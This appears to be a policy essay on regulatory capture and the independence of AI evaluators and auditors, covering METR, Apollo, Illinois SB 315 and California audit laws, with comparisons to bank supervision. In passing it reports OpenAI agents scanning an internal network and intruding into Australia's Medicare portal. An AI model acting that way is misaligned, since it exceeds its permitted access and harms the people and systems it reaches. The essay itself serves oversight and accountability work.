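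OpenAI's public statements don't show that its safety staff persuaded it to support the audits. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced the position at a roundtable with lawmakers. By then OpenAI had several other reasons to support some regulation, including the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' letter about pacing, and lawmakers' reaction to Coxon's resignation. A dated memo showing that the safety team asked for audits before the company backed them would be better evidence. An aide who can't get the memo could ask Lehane which parts of the bill OpenAI's safety staff want but the company doesn't support.

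## Checking that the exchange is independent and changes decisions

Suppose OpenAI did tell that aide what its safety staff want from an audit law. She would understand audits better, but she would have learned about them from a company the law would cover. Regulators of any technical industry have this problem, and some end up serving the companies they oversee, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

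*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A harmful law that no company asked for isn't capture, and neither is a useful law that companies lobbied for. Capture is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is. An organiser can more easily check whether an exchange makes capture likely and whether it has changed any decisions.

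### Capture without bad faith

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture need not be "corrupt". Suppose a regulator has to write a rule on how companies test the monitoring of their internal agents. Few people have run such a test, and most of them work for AI companies. They sincerely recommend the test they know, but their employers already pass it, so a rule based on it changes nothing.

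*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details. The companies know the statistics better and can produce more of them, so anyone who argues with them on those terms feels they are losing.

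Hopes of a future job can have a similar effect, making an official reluctant to annoy the people who might hire her even if she trades no favours with the company. In the cheap-talk example, messages became more informative as the two sides' preferences moved closer. But if the official's preferences move towards the company's, she may understand the company perfectly and still make a worse decision for the public.

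A company can also end up with lenient evaluators without asking anyone to be lenient. If it invites back only the evaluators it found reasonable to deal with, the difficult ones gradually disappear, even if each report is honest.

Safety staff can lend credibility to positions they did not choose. Suppose a researcher truthfully tells an aide that her tests went well, and then a colleague from her company's policy team argues against an audit deadline. The aide may remember the researcher as opposing the deadline too. Before agreeing to attend such a meeting, the researcher should ask what position her colleague will use her work to support. If she disagrees with it or has no opinion, she should tell the aide.

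### What 17 interviews found in 2024, and what came later

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

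| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics, mainly through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Controlling information, by withholding some and promoting the rest | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
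| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about industry's influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was the classic theory of capture and a common accusation at the time.

Some experts thought that companies' voluntary policies, including Anthropic's first safety framework, were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues say this isn't always harmful. But a legislator who starts from a company's framework may never consider a rule that no company has proposed.

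The counts record what a small group believed almost three years ago, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the US, Britain or the EU. The table may also have reminded interviewees of channels they would not have mentioned unprompted.

*Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a later analysis of news articles that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The patterns resemble methods used by the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles provide good examples of these patterns but don't reliably show how common they are, because journalists rarely report that a company had no influence.

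Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

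Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of capture. But the study could not observe private meetings, and most of the channels that experts named in 2024 don't involve public comments. A comment with few citations can also be influential if it comes from a company whose cooperation the agency needs.

An agency can cite a public comment without being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. A civil society group that finds its name in a final rule should therefore compare the rule with the draft before claiming success.

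### Are AI companies ordinary companies?

The argument for treating AI companies as ordinary profit-seeking firms is that only large investors and technology companies can pay for the computing power the most capable models need, and these funders expect a return. On this view, a company whose founders care about safety has to behave much like its competitors or lose its funding, and its unusual board and safety framework will last only as long as they don't cost too much. If this is right, outsiders should treat an AI company's policy proposals as lobbying, even when a former safety campaigner wrote them.

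Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally fits this view. So does Wei and colleagues' observation that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

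The same article reports that technology lobbyists fought a similar requirement in Illinois, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. This could reflect sincere concern about safety. It could also be good business, since a large company may want the law to make its competitors pay for what it already does. An aide can judge whether the audits would find anything without knowing which explanation is right.

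The reply to the sceptics is that rules written without the companies' safety staff will be poorly informed. In June 2026, for example, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network, and staff decided the test could continue. A regulator who had never spoken to safety staff might have required better monitoring tools, although the more serious problem was how people responded to the alert.

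Outsiders should rely on safety staff for facts and methods, and treat the company's policy position as that of an interested party. A company can still influence a rule by choosing which facts its staff present, so outsiders should also ask for results that count against the company's position, and have someone else check any fact that strongly favours it. Wei and colleagues also recommend building independently funded expertise in government and civil society. Without it, a regulator may have nobody outside the companies to ask.

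### Evaluators' money and friends

The independence of outside evaluators, the obvious people to do the checking, became a political dispute in September 2026. The White House wanted the industry to police itself, so it mattered who could be trusted to examine the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies.

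Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. They singled out people at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

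METR answered that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second point applies to the investigation but not to later work. METR has now agreed to assess OpenAI again, so readers can reasonably ask whether the same investigator will take part.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes other ties that METR has disclosed. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR acknowledged that free use of AI products and access to unreleased models gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

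The two criticisms suggest opposite biases. Someone committed to preventing an AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while someone with friends at the company might understate it. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because the same person could be alarmed about AI in general and too generous about a friend's work. But neither kind of tie shows that a particular finding is wrong. The best check is to let someone with different ties examine the same records.

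An evaluator from outside the safety community may have other conflicts of interest. In mid-September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture pointed to the press releases.

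Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, said the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Requiring evaluators to have no ties might leave nobody competent to do the work. A more practical rule would bar people with close ties to a company from evaluating it, and require any other ties to be published with the report.

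Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may get too little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. According to the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortage of time. Daniel Kokotajlo says the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on 20 days may not get the job, which is an argument for a legal minimum.

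### Examiners inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both read internal records and get to know the staff. But bank supervisors can demand documents by law, their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, and a bank can't remove them for findings it dislikes. An AI evaluator depends on an agreement that the company can end.

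AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings. METR, for example, publishes its assessments of Anthropic. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public may learn of a serious problem only after a bank has failed.

Legal powers didn't prevent bank examiners from becoming too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), staff described excessive deference to banks and a reluctance to speak up within the New York Fed. One said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire people who weren't afraid to speak up and encourage them to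 do so.

A later case shows that hiring such people may not be enough. The New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the next year. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding that the bank lacked an adequate conflict of interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Examiners can also find problems without getting anyone to fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. So an evaluator's long list of findings is weak evidence that an AI company has become safer.

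The best evidence on rotation comes from banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often. It found no sign that supervisors' hopes of a job in banking explained the difference, which seemed to come partly from state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy. The study looked at alternating between agencies, so it doesn't show that moving individual examiners to a different bank would have the same effect.

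Several safeguards could work for AI:

- **Alternating organisations.** Every second or third assessment, a different evaluator could repeat part of the previous one's work. This costs time, and companies already worry about how many outsiders learn their secrets.
- **Recorded dissent.** An evaluator could let any member of its team publish a short disagreement with the report. This follows from Beim's findings and costs almost nothing.
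- **A waiting period.** US law generally bars a senior bank examiner from working for the bank for a year afterwards. The six-month wait in the model access agreement is shorter because the field is so small, and applies to competitors. It should also cover the company under assessment.
- **Protection for legal documents.** A bank can give a supervisor privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from others. A similar law for AI would weaken the companies' reason for excluding such documents, although a private evaluator might need official status to qualify.

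A contract can't give an evaluator the power to order changes at a company. The company can promise to consider the evaluator's advice, but only a government can force it to act when it doesn't want to.

### Who picks the auditor

Illinois and California passed three laws on AI audits in 2026, and all three let a company choose and pay its auditor. Only Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires large developers to be audited. California's SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", and the state's AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors.

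| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, every year if it is a large frontier developer | No | No, but the rules apply when an auditor checks controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The company, if it wants one; the state decides which organisations qualify | The company, from auditors registered with the state |
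| Who pays? | The developer | The company may pay market rates | The company may pay reasonable compensation |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | No | No | No explicit ban, but auditors must avoid interests that impair their independence |
| Who learns the result? | The public gets a summary | The organisation reports to the state on its methods and funding, not on each audit | The company gets the report |
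| Start | January 2028 at the earliest | State must publish its criteria by January 2028 | January 2029 |

The Illinois law requires auditors to have technical expertise as well as independence, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The fee must be the auditor's only financial interest in the developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. A public summary is due within 30 days after the developer receives the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

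An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer complied with the law and its own safety framework. A developer that commits to little in its framework can pass the audit while taking large risks.

SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire a verifier, but it gives them a reason to. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A company might therefore look for the verifier most likely to produce a favorable audit. The law also requires the state to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise on standards. This gives safety staff a formal role, but their employers will probably decide which engineers attend.

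AB 1405's independence rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are the most detailed. Auditors can't examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the area under audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor who wants a job there can apply once the report is finished. Audit reports must list any important gaps in the auditor's access. This list would help outsiders if they could see it, but the law doesn't require the company to publish the reports.

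The bans on linking fees to results prevent the crudest form of pressure, but a company can still hire someone else next year. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses the auditor matters a great deal. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that a plant met the standard when it didn't.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment in which they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

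Measuring a chimney's emissions is also much easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. Random assignment among a few dozen evaluators might send a biology specialist to assess cybersecurity. A state could instead keep a short list of qualified auditors for each subject, choose among them, and collect the fee from the developer.

### What companies promise in writing to share

A compliance audit depends on what the company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They published the ratings in December 2025 and revised them in 2026.

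In the revised version, Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write independent reports without suppression.

The promises to share information with governments and other companies varied more:

| Company | Score | What the framework specifies |
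|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | It will notify a "relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than its second level of safeguards |
| G42, based in the United Arab Emirates | 90% | It will share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the UAE government |
| Amazon | 75% | It describes ways to share threats with other developers and government agencies |
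| Google DeepMind | 50% | It lists types of information, but names recipients only vaguely, such as "appropriate government authorities" |
| OpenAI | 10% | It mentions working with government and industry, but not what it would share |

Even Anthropic's wording specifies no agency or deadline, and the company has since replaced the version of the framework that contained it. A promise that outsiders could check would be closer to "We will send CAISI the test results within five working days of deciding that a model needs stronger safeguards." Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored 25% or less on this criterion.

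Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI has published and shared much more than its framework requires. Anthropic's agreement with METR also gives METR more freedom to publish than any of the rated frameworks promised. But voluntary practice is easier to abandon, and in August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement about what it "may" share with outside testers. Anyone relying on a company's current openness should ask the company to write the practice into its framework or a contract.

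### A scorecard for the exchange

Five measures can show whether an exchange is working. Most are counts or dates, so both sides can usually publish them without revealing secrets.

The **days from internal knowledge to outside notice** start when an employee first sees evidence of the problem, even if lawyers haven't yet classified it as an incident, and end when the company tells an outsider who can act. The scorecard should also count the days from the event itself, to show any delay in discovering it.

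If an evaluator asks 50 questions and gets 42 full answers, 3 vague ones and 5 refusals, the share of questions answered in full is 84%. The evaluator should also list what the refused questions were about.

The evaluator counts the conclusions that a reader can't properly assess without the redacted text. A report with many harmless redactions may score better than one with a single important redaction.

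**Staff reachable in private** measures the share of employees working on the subject who can talk to the outsider without the company's approval or presence.

To check whether the exchange changed a decision, the company or regulator records what it plans to do beforehand, then what it did and why afterwards. Corrections to a report don't count unless they also changed a decision. For example, METR's 2025 review led Anthropic to fix or explain several points, but the public record doesn't show that this changed what the company did with a model.

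The table applies these measures to METR's agreement with Anthropic, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI agents' intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from internal knowledge to outside notice | Unknown; no public deadline | Unknown; no public deadline | 10 to 40, and 84 from the event itself |
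| Share of questions answered | Unknown | Unknown; Apollo can report a refusal to confirm an employee's statement | Unknown |
| Conclusions affected by redactions | Unknown; METR can dispute redactions in public | Unknown; Apollo can explain their effect | Unknown |
| Staff reachable in private | Number unknown; Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Number unknown; OpenAI authorises the contacts | Unknown |
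| Decisions changed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only one of the fifteen results has a figure. Many of the gaps under the two agreements are understandable because the work is recent, and the evaluators could fill them in when they report. The gaps in the Medicare case are harder to excuse, because Australian officials know what they asked OpenAI and whether they spoke to an engineer, and could publish both.

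The last measure will remain the hardest to judge. OpenAI announced its new process for disclosing misbehaviour six days after it told Australia about the intrusion, but nothing public shows that one led to the other. A company can also inflate the number of changes by planning something extreme and then dropping it. A year without changes might mean the company's decisions were already sound.

An evaluator should record what happened to each recommendation. If the company gave good reasons for rejecting some, the exchange may be working even if few decisions changed. If the company praised the recommendations but never answered them, the evaluator should publish that and consider whether staying involved makes the company look more accountable than it is.
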